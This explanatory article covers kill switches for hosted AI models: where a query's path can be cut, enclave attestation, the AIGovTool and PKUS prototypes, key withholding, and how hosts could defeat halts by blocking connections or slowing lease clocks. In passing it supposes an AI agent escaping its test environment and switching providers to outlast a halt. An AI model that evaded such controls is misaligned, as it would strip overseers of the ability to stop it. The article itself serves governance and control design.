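# Kill switches for hosted AI systems: how a custodian can halt a serving enclave and what happens to dependent clients

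## How a hosted model answers a query and where it can be stopped

A hosted AI model runs on servers, usually in large data centres, and answers queries that arrive over a network. Its clients, which may be people, programs or companies, do not have the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, but clients without these depend on someone else to keep running it.

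*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the payments company PayPal runs open-weight models (models whose developers have published the weights) inside its private network, but reaches closed models such as Claude and Gemini through a Google service. PayPal's copy of an open model would keep working if the developer withdrew the model, but PayPal would have no copy of Claude to fall back on if Google's service stopped offering it.

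A kill switch is a control that stops a system quickly in an emergency, outside the normal shutdown procedure. For a hosted model, it produces a halt, a state in which the model no longer answers. The custodian, who controls the weights or the approvals that the model needs to run, is best placed to use one. The custodian may also be the host, on whose machines the model runs, but often is not. US legislators took up the idea in 2026, and IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes a bill from that July that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to halt them. The singular "switch" is misleading, because a query passes through many points on its way to a model and can be dropped at most of them.

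### The path of a query

Suppose a programmer at a large company asks a model to find the fault in some code. The programmer's software sends the text, the name of the model and a key that identifies the caller. The request goes first to a gateway, a server that checks requests before passing them on. Model providers run their own gateways and publish little about them. Large customers sometimes put another gateway in front of the provider's. PayPal's is unusually well documented and connects more than 12,000 developers to over 100 models.

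PayPal's gateway first authenticates the caller. It then looks up the model in a registry, checks whether the caller may use it, obtains the credential that the outside vendor will accept, and checks the caller's rate and spending limits. It rewrites the address and forwards the request only after these steps. In a benchmark, Sasidharan and colleagues measured the gateway's median delay at 4 milliseconds. The programmer never sees the vendor's credential, so PayPal can cut a caller off without the vendor's help.

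The request now reaches the provider, or one of several companies that serve the provider's model. Anthropic reported in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that it served Claude through its own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, on three families of chips. Software called a load balancer spreads requests over pools of servers. Follow-up questions tend to go back to the server that answered the first one.

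These routes are separate, so a change takes time to reach all of them. When Anthropic found in 2025 that some requests were going to the wrong servers, it deployed a fix on 4 September. The fix had reached Anthropic's own platform and Google's by 16 September, and Amazon's by 18 September. This repair was not an emergency, and an emergency halt might be faster, but a custodian who wants to stop a model everywhere would still have to stop it on each platform.

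There are usually several running copies of the model behind the load balancer, and sometimes a queue. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built at the Chinese company Ant Group. One component holds the client's connection and sits in front of the queue, and a dispatcher assigns each request to a copy. An agent on each machine controls the chips and starts or stops the copies. Clients of the online service expect an immediate answer, while those on the cheapest tier leave a request in the queue and check back later.

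Anthropic's models are too big for one chip, so each copy runs on tens of chips or more. The copy produces its answer in small pieces called tokens, while keeping a working memory of the conversation so far (the KV cache). The tokens stream back along the same path to the programmer's screen. PayPal's gateway translates them into the client's format as they pass and records the cost at the end. Until the last token arrives, the query is an in-flight request. If a halt comes before then, the request must be finished, saved or sent elsewhere, or it is lost.

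### Enclaves and attestation

The administrators of an ordinary server can in principle read anything in its memory, including a model's weights. A custodian who wants to place a model on someone else's machines therefore needs to hide the weights from those administrators, usually by running the model in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes an enclave as an isolated environment inside a computer that encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. An administrator who copied the enclave's memory would get only encrypted data. Intel, AMD, Arm and Amazon all sell versions of this technology. A serving enclave is one that runs a model and answers queries.

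An enclave is of little use to a distant custodian who cannot tell what is running inside it. Attestation supplies the evidence. The hardware measures the code in the enclave and signs the result with a key that the host cannot extract, and the custodian checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. Say the custodian has approved one particular version of the serving program, and the host has loaded a version altered to write the weights to disk. The measurements differ, so the custodian keeps back the key that would decrypt the weights, and the model never starts. (RAND also applies the word "attestation" to assurances about a model's performance or fairness, which is a much wider sense.)

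This lets the custodian remotely refuse to let the model run, but the custodian cannot keep it running, since the host still owns the machine and can unplug it.

"Enclave" has a second meaning in AI security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable state attackers, uses "Weight Enclave" for an isolated subnetwork that holds the weights and every system with direct access to them. A Weight Enclave sits in a single facility, has no connection to outside networks, and physically limits how much data can leave. It may contain many machines, whose chips need their own hardware protection. From here on, "enclave" means a hardware enclave.

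### Seven places to cut the path

In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji sort possible interventions by the level at which they act, who owns the control at that level, and how narrow or broad the action is. They point out that the owner need not be the model's developer. The table applies the same three criteria to seven points along the path of a query.

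| Level | Who usually holds the control | A narrow action | A broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account or key | The provider, or a client company with its own gateway | Revoke one caller's key | Close the model to every account |
| Routing | The provider or cloud platform | Take one pool of servers out of use | Remove every route to the model |
| Model copy | The host | Stop one copy | Stop all copies |
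| Enclave | The custodian, through keys or approvals | Refuse one enclave | Refuse every enclave |
| Chip | The host, or a licence issuer where chips need licences | Disconnect one chip | Disable a whole fleet |
| Network | The host or a network operator | Block one address | Cut the site off |
| Building power | The site operator or electricity supplier | Switch off one rack | Switch off the site |

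Controls near the top of the table can distinguish one client from another, which most of those near the bottom cannot do. A gateway can identify the caller and the requested model, but a circuit breaker stops everything on its circuit, which may include other companies' models and services unrelated to AI. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore advise looking for the least disruptive intervention that will end the incident. Blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop a malicious customer. An AI agent that has escaped its test environment unnoticed may need several broader measures at once, with coordination between the owners of those controls.

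Cutting the power has the advantage of stopping every copy of the model in the building, whoever is using it. Revoking a key leaves every copy running and available to other clients and the provider's own staff. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, a news report from September 2026, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer says that a stop at the scale of one building or data centre "could be trivially easy". But a model served from many buildings has to be stopped in each of them.

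None of the seven necessarily stops the client, as the law professor Thinh Nguyen points out in the same report. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the small program that sends the model instructions and acts on its answers. If one provider's model stops responding, the harness can switch to another's. This is a sensible fallback for a business, but a serious gap for anyone trying to stop a rogue agent, because halting the model it is using may only interrupt it.

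### Failing closed and failing open

Any of these controls can break down or lose contact with the people in charge of it. A control fails closed if the system stops when a required approval or signal is missing, and fails open if the system continues. PayPal's gateway is designed to do both. It rejects requests when the service that checks permissions is unavailable, but still processes them when the service that collects usage statistics is unavailable. Sasidharan and colleagues reason that an access rule is ineffective if it lapses during an outage, whereas a fault in the statistics should not interrupt anyone's service.

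In PayPal's system, administrators change access rules by publishing a new bundle of policies, and a gateway that cannot load the new bundle keeps the last one that worked. This is surely right for everyday operation, since a typing error should not take every model offline. But if the new bundle contains the instruction to block a dangerous model, a gateway that fails to load it will keep enforcing the old rules, which allow the model. A system can therefore fail closed when its permission checks break and still keep serving a model when the order to stop it fails to load.

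The alternative is to require a message to keep the model running rather than to stop it. Locomotives have long used this principle, braking if the driver stops responding. In AIGovTool, a research prototype, the enclave hosting the model stops answering when the custodian goes offline. A lost connection therefore cannot prevent a halt, though it can cause an unintended one. Every client also loses service when the custodian has an outage.

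### Stopping in order, stopping at once, and deleting

An orderly shutdown protects work in progress. In ModelLess, the system first closes the copy to new requests. It then handles the requests already inside according to what the client is paying for. It can save a half-finished low-priority request and resume it later, or put it safely back in the queue before aborting it. The system releases the chips' memory only after this step. If saving fails, the copy stays closed to new requests until it has recovered, which is another example of failing closed.

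A kill switch may skip this orderly shutdown. Stopping abruptly loses the in-flight requests and interrupts whatever clients were doing with the answers. The time saved depends on the system. For the language model GLM-5.2 on eight chips, Shi and colleagues put the release of the chips at about one second, and in a four-hour trial low-priority work took a few seconds to clear. When an orderly shutdown is that fast, saving time is a weak reason to skip it. A better reason is that the procedure is software, and in some emergencies the operator may suspect that an intruder or the model has tampered with it.

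A halt also doesn't show what happened to the weights. A sleeping ModelLess copy has released its chips but keeps its weights in the host machine's ordinary memory, and it can answer again about four seconds after a wake-up. A copy that has to start from scratch needs over four minutes. From the outside, the two look the same until a request arrives. ModelLess is designed to put copies to sleep routinely. When the Ant Group researchers replayed a week of real traffic under a rule that put models to sleep after a minute idle, the average chip had to return to its owner about 99 times a day.

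Unlike a halt, deleting the weights prevents the host from restarting the model from that copy, though it doesn't affect copies held elsewhere. A custodian who has an enclave erase its weights will normally still have the original. Deletion is the wrong choice for a pause, but a custodian who fears that the host will restart the model without permission has reason to want more than a halt.

### Who decides, who orders, who acts, who restarts

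Controlling a kill switch involves four roles. Somebody decides that the model should stop, somebody with authority gives the order, somebody with access to the controls carries it out, and somebody may later allow the model to run again. In a small company, one engineer might fill all four roles.

One party can order a halt to a hosted model while another carries it out. In June 2026 the US government used an export control order to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Responsibility for a halt can also be unclear inside companies. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should halt a model embedded in business software.

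CSET's analysis adds practical questions that must be settled before an order can work: where the incident is coming from, who owns the relevant control, how to reach them, and how to verify that the intervention took effect. Verification is difficult if a sleeping copy can be running again in four seconds.

The party that can stop a model need not be the one that can restart it. At PayPal, a business unit's administrator can switch a model off for that unit but cannot override a lock set by the company's platform administrators. Many people can therefore stop a model within their own part of the company, but only a few can lift a company-wide block. This seems reasonable where a needless halt does little harm. It is less suitable where clients depend on the model for urgent work, because a platform administrator's mistake, unlike a local administrator's, can't be fixed quickly unless someone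 at that level is available.

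## An enclave that stops answering when its custodian goes offline

AIGovTool lets a custodian stop a model running on someone else's machine by taking the custodian's own server offline. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, developed it with Mithril Security, a Paris startup that specialised in enclaves, and published it in November 2023. It is a proof of concept.

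### Leasing a model to a host that must not see it

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a custodian with a valuable model and a host (the "borrower", in FLI's terms) that wants to run the model on its own infrastructure. A hospital, for instance, might want this so that its patients' scans don't leave the building. Ordinarily the custodian would have to give the host a copy of the weights, and FLI considers it trivial for the host to extract them without the custodian knowing.

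The custodian wants hidden weights, a trustworthy record of how much the host uses the model, and an off-switch that the host cannot remove. FLI imagined a country such as the United States leasing advanced models to its allies on these terms, with the model protected from the ally and the ally's data kept confidential.

The host supplies both the machine and its network connection, so it could discard an order to stop. AIGovTool therefore makes the enclave depend on approvals from the custodian. A host that blocks the connection also blocks the approvals the enclave needs to keep answering.

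### The nine steps

AIGovTool consists of three programs. The client's program sends queries. The enclave server runs on the host's machine and holds the model. The custodian server, which the custodian controls, supplies the model, records its use and grants each client a budget of queries. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* sets out a full cycle in nine steps:

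1. The custodian ships the enclave server to the host. It contains the serving program, with the usage rules built in, but no model.
2. The custodian starts its own server, sets the number of queries that the client may make at first, and waits for the enclave to connect.
3. The host starts the enclave server, which contacts the custodian and sends an attestation report. The two servers agree on an encryption key.
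4. The custodian, having verified the enclave, encrypts the model and sends it.
5. A client sends a query to the enclave.
6. The enclave checks that the client is within its budget, runs the model and returns the result.
7. If the client has used up its budget and wants to make another query, the enclave requests an extension from the custodian.
8. The custodian approves or refuses the extension.
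9. The custodian can shut down its own server at any time, and any further queries to the enclave fail.

The secrecy of the weights depends on step 3, which uses attested TLS. TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic and normally lets a browser check that it has reached the right site. Attested TLS adds the enclave's attestation report to this check. After this check, the custodian and the enclave share a key that the host does not have.

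Attestation and key agreement have to be linked. Otherwise a dishonest host could forward a genuine enclave's report, substitute its own key, and receive the model in readable form. Mithril Security compares the arrangement to digital rights management, the technology that film and music sellers use to limit what buyers can do with a file.

Steps 7 and 8 let the custodian refuse further queries from one client while still approving them for others, which is a narrower control than the off-switch in step 9. Step 9 stops every enclave that relies on the server, so a custodian with several hosts would need a separate server for each to halt them one at a time.

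Running the model takes the cooperation of everyone involved, so parties other than the custodian can also stop it. In reply to a security assessment of BlindAI, the serving software beneath AIGovTool, Mithril Security (2023) noted that the host's operating system controls when the enclave's threads run. A host can therefore deny the enclave processor time without unplugging the machine. In the test version, a cloud company could do the same, because Mithril Security's instructions put the enclave on virtual machines that the user rents from Microsoft's Azure.

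### The demonstration and its limits

For the demonstration, Mithril Security ran COVIDNet, a model that checks medical images for signs of COVID-19, in an enclave based on Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions), a feature of some Intel processors. Mithril Security had already used the model in a tutorial, *Confidential Medical Image Analysis with COVID-Net and BlindAI*, where the enclave protected hospitals' data from the company providing the service. In AIGovTool, the enclave also protected the provider's model from the host.

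In one part of the demonstration, a client used up its quota and could make no more queries until the custodian granted more. In the other, the custodian shut down its server and the enclave denied the client access. Mithril Security's account doesn't include timings for either part.

COVIDNet is easy to stop because each request is a single short computation that classifies an image. A language model may spend minutes on an answer, and an agent built on one may be in the middle of a long task when the enclave halts.

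FLI acknowledged that the prototype was not necessarily ready to deploy, because it ran on ordinary processors (CPUs), which are slow for this work, and certain attacks on the hardware still needed mitigation. Writing about BlindAI in *Mithril Security Summer Update*, Raphaël Millet of Mithril Security called it "quite unrealistic" to run large language models without the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally serve them. The demonstration shows that the switch's logic can work, but on a model far smaller than those a custodian would most want to control.

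The security audit of BlindAI also provides little information about the off-switch. Mithril Security had replied to the assessment by May 2023, and the AIGovTool repository dates from July, so the audit probably never covered the code that enforces the switch. Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi, who carried out the audit for the French security company Quarkslab, reported one low-severity vulnerability and seven weaknesses that they listed for information only. Millet later wrote that the audit had found no vulnerabilities, which is a slight exaggeration.

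### Whether the switch works at once

Mithril Security gives two conflicting descriptions of the budget check. In its account of the demonstration, the enclave contacts the custodian's server before each run of the model to confirm that the client has budget left. In its list of nine steps, the enclave checks the budget itself and contacts the custodian only when the budget has run out.

How quickly the off-switch works depends on which account is right. If the enclave contacts the custodian before every query, the first query after the shutdown fails. If the enclave keeps its own count, a client with 1,000 queries left can still make them while the custodian's server is off. At 50 queries an hour, the halt would take effect 20 hours late. A client that saved its queries could use them a month later, because the budget limits the number of queries but sets no deadline for using them.

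Mithril Security's description of the switch suggests that the enclave contacts the custodian before every query. The company writes that the custodian can block all future use "with immediate effect", which would be false if clients could spend their remaining query budget first. The list of steps may simply omit this contact. The demonstration doesn't settle the question, because the published account doesn't give the number of queries the client had left when the custodian shut down. Contact before every query is therefore the likelier design, but unconfirmed. A short test of the software would settle the question by granting a client ten queries, letting it use three, then shutting down the custodian's server and sending a fourth.

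Even if the enclave keeps its own count, the custodian can limit the delay by granting small budgets. If it grants ten queries at a time, each client can make at most ten after the shutdown, and the enclave must contact the custodian once for every ten queries. A small budget is in effect a lease, a permission to run that expires and needs renewal, but it expires after a number of queries rather than minutes.

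### What remains in the enclave, and how service returns

None of the nine steps removes the model from the enclave, so erasing it takes a separate mechanism. After a halt, the weights probably stay in the enclave's memory for as long as the enclave runs. Goudarzi and colleagues found that somebody could overload BlindAI by sending it several models, because it had no way to move data to disk when memory ran short. This suggests that BlindAI, and AIGovTool after it, kept models only in memory.

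But the host could lose the model by accident. If a hospital technician responded to the halt by restarting the machine, this would probably erase the hospital's only copy of the weights. The new enclave would have to pass attestation before receiving the model again, and the custodian's server can't send it while offline. The enclave program might also crash by itself. Goudarzi and colleagues noted that BlindAI's code did not handle errors properly, and a missing reply from the custodian is an error the program would have to handle. If it crashed, the halt would still work, but the model would be lost from memory.

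Mithril Security does not say whether turning the custodian's server back on restores service. In step 2, the server waits for an enclave to connect, so recovery depends largely on whether a halted enclave keeps trying. If it does, the server and enclave may only need to repeat the attestation and agree on a new key, and the model could be answering again within moments. Otherwise, someone at the host has to restart the enclave, and the custodian has to resend the model.

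Either way, the custodian can restore service by repeating the cycle from step 2, though it may need the host's help. The host cannot do this without the custodian. It is also unclear what happens to the record of used queries. The custodian sets the initial budget when it starts its server, so a restart might reset every client's budget.

### The cost of depending on two servers

Deliberate halts should be rare, but an accidental outage of the custodian's server has the same effect as the off-switch. Suppose that the enclave contacts the custodian before every query, that each of the two is up 99.9% of the time, and that they fail independently. Clients get answers only when both are up, and the probability of this is

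0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998001,

or about 99.8%. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the enclave alone would be down for about 8.8 hours a year, and the enclave and custodian together leave clients without service for about 17.5 hours. The off-switch has doubled the downtime before anyone has used it.

If the two servers fail independently, their outages are expected to overlap for only about 32 seconds a year, so the total downtime is nearly the sum of the two servers' downtimes. If both servers relied on the same cloud region, more of their outages would overlap and the total would be smaller. The network connection between them can also fail. If it too is up 99.9% of the time, the total rises to about 26 hours a year.

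These figures are for a single host. If a custodian has 50 hosts, their enclaves would fail at different times, but the custodian's own 8.8 hours of downtime would stop all 50 at once. In FLI's example of leasing models to allied countries, a fault in one American server could cut off several governments from the model in the same minute. An enemy could cause this by disabling only that server.

Engineers usually deal with an unreliable server by adding a second. If either of two custodian servers can approve queries, and they fail independently, both will be down at once for only about 32 seconds a year, and total downtime falls back to about 8.8 hours. But the custodian must now shut down both servers to stop the model, which will keep running if the custodian forgets the backup. Automatic failover, which starts a replacement whenever a server disappears, would undo the halt within moments.

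When several custodians share control, letting any one of them halt the model also increases accidental downtime. Millet listed "multi-party model ownership" among the features planned for AIGovTool, without explaining how it would work. Suppose five owners each ran a server with 99.9% availability, and the enclave needed approval from all of them. Any owner could halt the model alone, but accidental downtime would rise to about 44 hours a year. If the enclave needed approval from only three of the five, a minimum known as a quorum, the owners' servers would cause less than a second of downtime a year, but three owners would have to withdraw together to stop the model.

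### Leases, and the time they add to a halt

A custodian can reduce accidental downtime by granting a time-based lease. Under a ten-minute lease, the enclave may answer queries for ten minutes without contacting the custodian again, after which it needs new permission. Clients do not notice a custodian outage that begins and ends while the lease is valid.

How much this helps depends on the pattern of outages and on whether the enclave requests a new lease every minute or only when the old one ends. The custodian's 8.8 hours of downtime a year might come as about 105 outages of five minutes each, twelve of about 44 minutes, or a single long one. The table shows how much service clients would lose in a year because of the custodian, on top of the enclave's own 8.8 hours of downtime, if the enclave keeps trying to reconnect throughout an outage.

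| Arrangement | Delay before a halt | Lost to 5-minute outages | Lost to 44-minute outages | Lost to one long outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact before every query | None | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Ten-minute lease, renewed when it ends | 5 minutes on average, 10 at most | 2.2 hours | 7.8 hours | 8.7 hours |
| Ten-minute lease, renewed every minute | 9.5 minutes on average, 10 at most | None | 6.9 hours | 8.6 hours |

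The 2.2 hours in the middle row is the total loss from 105 five-minute outages. An outage of that length that starts at a random point in a ten-minute lease has an even chance of including the moment of renewal. When it does, clients lose 2.5 minutes on average, so the average loss per outage is 1.25 minutes, which adds up to 2.2 hours over 105 outages.

Renewing the lease every minute prevents short outages from interrupting the enclave, but it also means that the lease is almost always nearly full when the custodian decides to stop the enclave. The average delay before it stops almost doubles, although the maximum stays at ten minutes. A ten-minute lease helps very little during long outages, so it suits a custodian whose server often restarts for a few minutes, perhaps to install updates, better than one whose server fails once a year for most of a day.

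The delays in the table run only until the enclave stops accepting queries. A query that arrives in the last second of the lease still has to run, so a complete halt can take ten minutes plus the duration of the longest in-flight request. If some answers take five minutes, the custodian may have to wait fifteen. The enclave could check its lease while it produces an answer and stop when the lease ends, which would remove the extra wait but leave some clients with incomplete answers.

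A custodian can set the lease length according to the longest delay it will accept. If it must be able to stop a model within two minutes, and the longest answers take 90 seconds, the lease can last no more than 30 seconds. Clients will then notice almost any custodian outage longer than that. Whether a longer delay is tolerable depends on the reason for the halt. Ten minutes hardly matter in a dispute over an unpaid bill. But if the custodian discovers that somebody is using the model to attack computer systems, and the enclave handles 1,000 queries a minute, a ten-minute lease may allow another 10,000 queries.

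The custodian can avoid most of the delay by sending an explicit order to stop and also refusing to renew the lease. If the host is honest, the order gets through and the enclave can stop in seconds. If the order fails to arrive, for example because the host blocks it, the enclave stops only when the lease runs out. However, a host that actively resists a halt may be the one the custodian most urgently wants to stop. Such a host might also attack the switch by slowing the clock that times the lease, so a lease measured in minutes needs a clock that the host cannot slow down, while one measured in queries needs no clock.

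### A halt that looks like a crash

When the custodian's server stops responding, the enclave cannot determine whether the custodian shut the server down on purpose, the server crashed, or the host blocked the connection. It refuses queries in every case. This makes the switch hard to defeat, but clients see only a failed query and cannot tell a deliberate halt from a crash.

The difference between a crash and a deliberate halt matters to clients. A crash will probably be over soon, so it may be sensible to wait. A deliberate halt could last for months, so a hospital that knew of one would start looking for another way to read its scans.

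The custodian could sign a notice before going offline, and the enclave would pass it on to clients as proof that the halt was deliberate. If no notice arrived, clients could not tell whether the halt was deliberate, since the host could have suppressed the notice or the custodian might have had no time to send it.

Taking the server offline also stops the custodian from receiving usage records, because the server collects them. If the enclave keeps its own count of queries, clients could keep using the model without the custodian seeing it. The custodian would do better to leave its server running and refuse every request, as step 8 already lets it do for clients who want more budget. It would still receive reports, and clients would get a clear refusal. Shutting the server down could then be a backup in case an intruder took control of it or the custodian no longer trusted its software.

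### What became of AIGovTool

Development of the prototype seems to have stopped in 2023. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, Mithril Security created the repository on 25 July 2023 and last changed it on 30 November, the day of FLI's announcement. When the index last updated its record, in April 2025, the repository had no public forks on GitHub.

In early 2024, Mithril Security's founder, Daniel Huynh, had announced that the company would shift its resources to LaVague, a set of tools for building AI agents that operate websites, according to the startup news site Sifted. In an update that appears to date from that summer, Millet nevertheless promised that AIGovTool would run on GPUs by the end of the year and gain a "slow-down switch", presumably a setting between normal service and a halt. But H Company, another Paris startup, bought Mithril Security in the second half of 2024,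 according to two of Sifted's sources, and Huynh later left.

An enclave that stops when its custodian goes offline also stops when the custodian goes out of business or loses interest, which is a weakness in the design. If a hospital had relied on a server that Mithril Security ran, the company's turn to web agents could have ended the service even though nobody had decided that the model should stop. Only Mithril could have restarted it, and it might no longer have had the staff to do so.

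Enclaves have since moved beyond CPUs. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, in which an enclave on Nvidia H100 GPUs let the institute test a model while both sides kept their material confidential. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* discusses enclaves that include AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, and covers protecting both the model and the client's data. In October 2026, Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* that Anthropic had bought a company whose enclave technology was already in commercial use. The restriction to CPUs that made AIGovTool impractical for large language models is therefore no longer a basic obstacle.

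The idea of a machine that needs continuing approval also survives, on a much larger scale, in the essay *Keep the Future Human*. The essay proposes that clusters of AI chips capable of 10^18 operations per second should need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive reports of their use and requests to do more computation. AIGovTool's custodian server did both jobs for a single model.

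## Erasing a model inside an enclave, and whether the host can defeat the switch

AIGovTool can halt a model, but the weights stay in an enclave on the host's machine. PKUS, a research system from Peking University, lets an owner remotely delete weights from an enclave and get back signed evidence of the deletion (Cai, An and colleagues, 2025, *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models*). A protocol called AegisProto manages its enclaves.

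PKUS is intended for organisations that might license valuable expertise, such as legal procedures or methods of financial analysis, to an AI service if they could later withdraw it. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads new knowledge through the whole model, so nobody can cleanly remove one contributor's share. PKUS instead trains each contribution into adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a base model's calculations. The base model runs on unprotected GPUs, while each owner's adapters run in a separate enclave on the server's CPU. The enclave receives intermediate values from the GPUs and returns corrections.

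The owner is therefore the custodian of the adapters but not of the base model, and erasure removes only the adapters.

### How AegisProto erases an adapter

The enclave already contains the erasure routine when the adapter arrives. The operator (the host) starts the enclave from an open-source program. Anyone can rebuild the program bit for bit and compare its measurement with the one in the attestation report. The owner and the operator also agree on a plan that names the owner, the base model and the permitted clients, each with an optional expiry date or cap on requests. The attestation report includes a fingerprint of this plan. The owner then sends the adapter, encrypted with a key it shares only with that enclave.

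Withdrawing the adapter takes four steps:

1. The owner signs a revocation request and sends it to the enclave.
2. The enclave verifies the request, so the operator cannot forge one.
3. The enclave writes zeros over all memory that may contain adapters, the client list or intermediate results. Compilers sometimes remove writes that appear to have no purpose, so the routine includes a safeguard against this.
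4. The enclave produces a final attestation report containing a revocation marker, which goes to the owner and, where relevant, to the affected clients.

An owner who objects to only one client can send a signed update that removes that client's permission and leaves the adapter in place.

Cai and colleagues' only estimate of erasure speed is "in seconds", which comes from a qualitative comparison with other methods, not a timed experiment. The estimate is plausible because the test enclave had 16 gigabytes of memory, and a server that writes 10 gigabytes a second would overwrite all of it in under two seconds. The largest adapter had 2.1 million parameters, which would occupy only about 4 megabytes at two bytes each.

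The experiments mostly measured how PKUS affects normal service. With GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), an average request took 7.1 seconds on the GPU alone, 12.0 seconds with PKUS and 69.1 seconds with the entire model in a CPU enclave. With the slightly larger Llama-3.2-1B, the times were 5.2, 8.3 and 86.2 seconds. Two cryptographic methods that need no enclave took between 25 minutes and 1 hour 43 minutes. PKUS stayed within one percentage point of the best conventionally trained version on every task. These models are small by current standards, so the results give little indication of the delay on a model that needs tens of chips.

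When no permitted adapter remains, PKUS sets the correction to zero and the base model keeps answering. The accuracy tests suggest that these answers might be no better than guesses. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, GPT-2 Large scored 93.8% with its adapter and 49.6% without any extra training. Unless the operator adds an error message, a client that ignores the revocation marker could keep receiving such answers.

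### What the final attestation proves

The final report is evidence that a genuine chip ran the published program and that it reached the point where it issues the marker. The owner infers the erasure from the program's code. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the enclave technology in AMD's recent server chips, notes that attestation proves which code was loaded, not that the code is correct. If the erasure routine misses a region of memory, the enclave will still issue the marker. If the code is open source, the owner can look for such a mistake before sending anything.

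The report covers only one enclave, so it doesn't show whether copies of the adapter remain in another enclave, in a backup or with the owner. The operator can also keep the encrypted file that passed through its machine on the way into the enclave. That file is useless without the key, but if the key leaks, the operator can decrypt the adapter.

A host can prevent erasure by cutting the connection. The request never arrives, the adapter stays in memory, and the owner receives no marker. Cai and colleagues treat a missing marker as a sign that the cleanup failed. That is the prudent assumption, although the host might also have let the erasure finish and then blocked the report. Any client permissions with a cap on requests will eventually run out, so the disconnected adapter may become unusable without being erased.

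The designers could program the enclave to erase its copy of the model after, say, a day without a message from the owner. A host could still prevent this by denying the enclave processor time. The paused enclave could not serve requests, but its memory would stay intact. With automatic erasure, a long outage at the owner's end would also erase every hosted copy, and the owner would have to send them all again.

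### Refusing the key

A custodian can also control a model through the key that decrypts its weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes a reference design for doing this in a commercial service. The encrypted weights are stored in ordinary cloud storage, and the enclave's program contains no secrets. When a server starts, the enclave copies in the encrypted weights and sends a key server an attestation document that includes a new public key. The key server checks the document, encrypts the model's key so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it back. The enclave then decrypts the weights and starts answering queries.

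If the custodian refuses to release the key, new and restarted servers cannot load the model. Servers that are already running don't need the key again because they have the decrypted weights in memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline by default for especially risky models and connecting it only when a server has to decrypt the weights. In AIGovTool, the model halts when the custodian's server goes offline, but in this design the key server can normally be offline while the model runs.

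Refusing the key therefore stops a service only as fast as its servers restart. If each copy restarts at random, once every 30 days on average, about half will still be running three weeks after the refusal, and 5% after 90 days. The custodian could shorten this by writing a daily restart into the enclave's program, so that every copy stops within a day. ModelLess, Ant Group's serving system, needs about four minutes to start a copy from scratch. At that speed, a daily restart would take each copy offline for about 0.3% of the time. A cooperative host can make the refusal take effect immediately by restarting everything at once.

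The key server's location determines who can refuse. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places:

- The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient. But the cloud company could technically use the key itself, and so could an intruder who took over the custodian's administrator account and changed the access rules.
- On a machine that the custodian owns, the custodian can refuse without anyone's help, but it has to build a secure key server and check attestations correctly.
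- Inside the enclave, the key never leaves protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels for model weights as effectively requiring this.

Putting the key server inside the enclave seems to give the best protection against theft but make halting harder. The key is then on the host's premises, so the custodian can no longer withhold it by switching off its own machine. The custodian would need another control, such as a lease that the enclave has to renew.

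The same design calls for a log of every use of the key. After a refusal, the custodian can use the log to find which enclaves received the key earlier and may still be running. The custodian must also withdraw access from old versions of the enclave program. If it retires a version because of a security flaw but leaves that version on the approved list, an attacker can start the flawed program, obtain the key legitimately and then exploit the flaw.

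### Approval, key or erasure

| Action | Copies already running | If the host cuts the connection | To restore service | Evidence of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold approval | Stop at the next check or when the lease ends | They stop anyway | Approve again | No receipt, but the attested program cannot answer without approval |
| Withhold the key | Continue until they restart | They continue until they restart | Release the key, then load the weights | The log shows which enclaves have had the key |
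| Erase | Stop within seconds of the order | They keep the weights | Send the model to a newly attested enclave | A signed report from the enclave |

Erasure gives the best evidence but depends on the host delivering the order. Withholding approval leaves the weights in place, but it is the only one of these actions that stops running copies even if a hostile host cuts the connection. A custodian in a dispute with its host would do best to withhold both approval and the key, then attempt erasure. If the marker arrives, the weights in that enclave are gone. If it doesn't, the model has still stopped answering, and a restart will not bring it back.

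The custodian could also destroy its only copy of the key. This would make every encrypted copy of the model useless, including the custodian's own and any that the host has saved. It would not affect enclaves that are already running.

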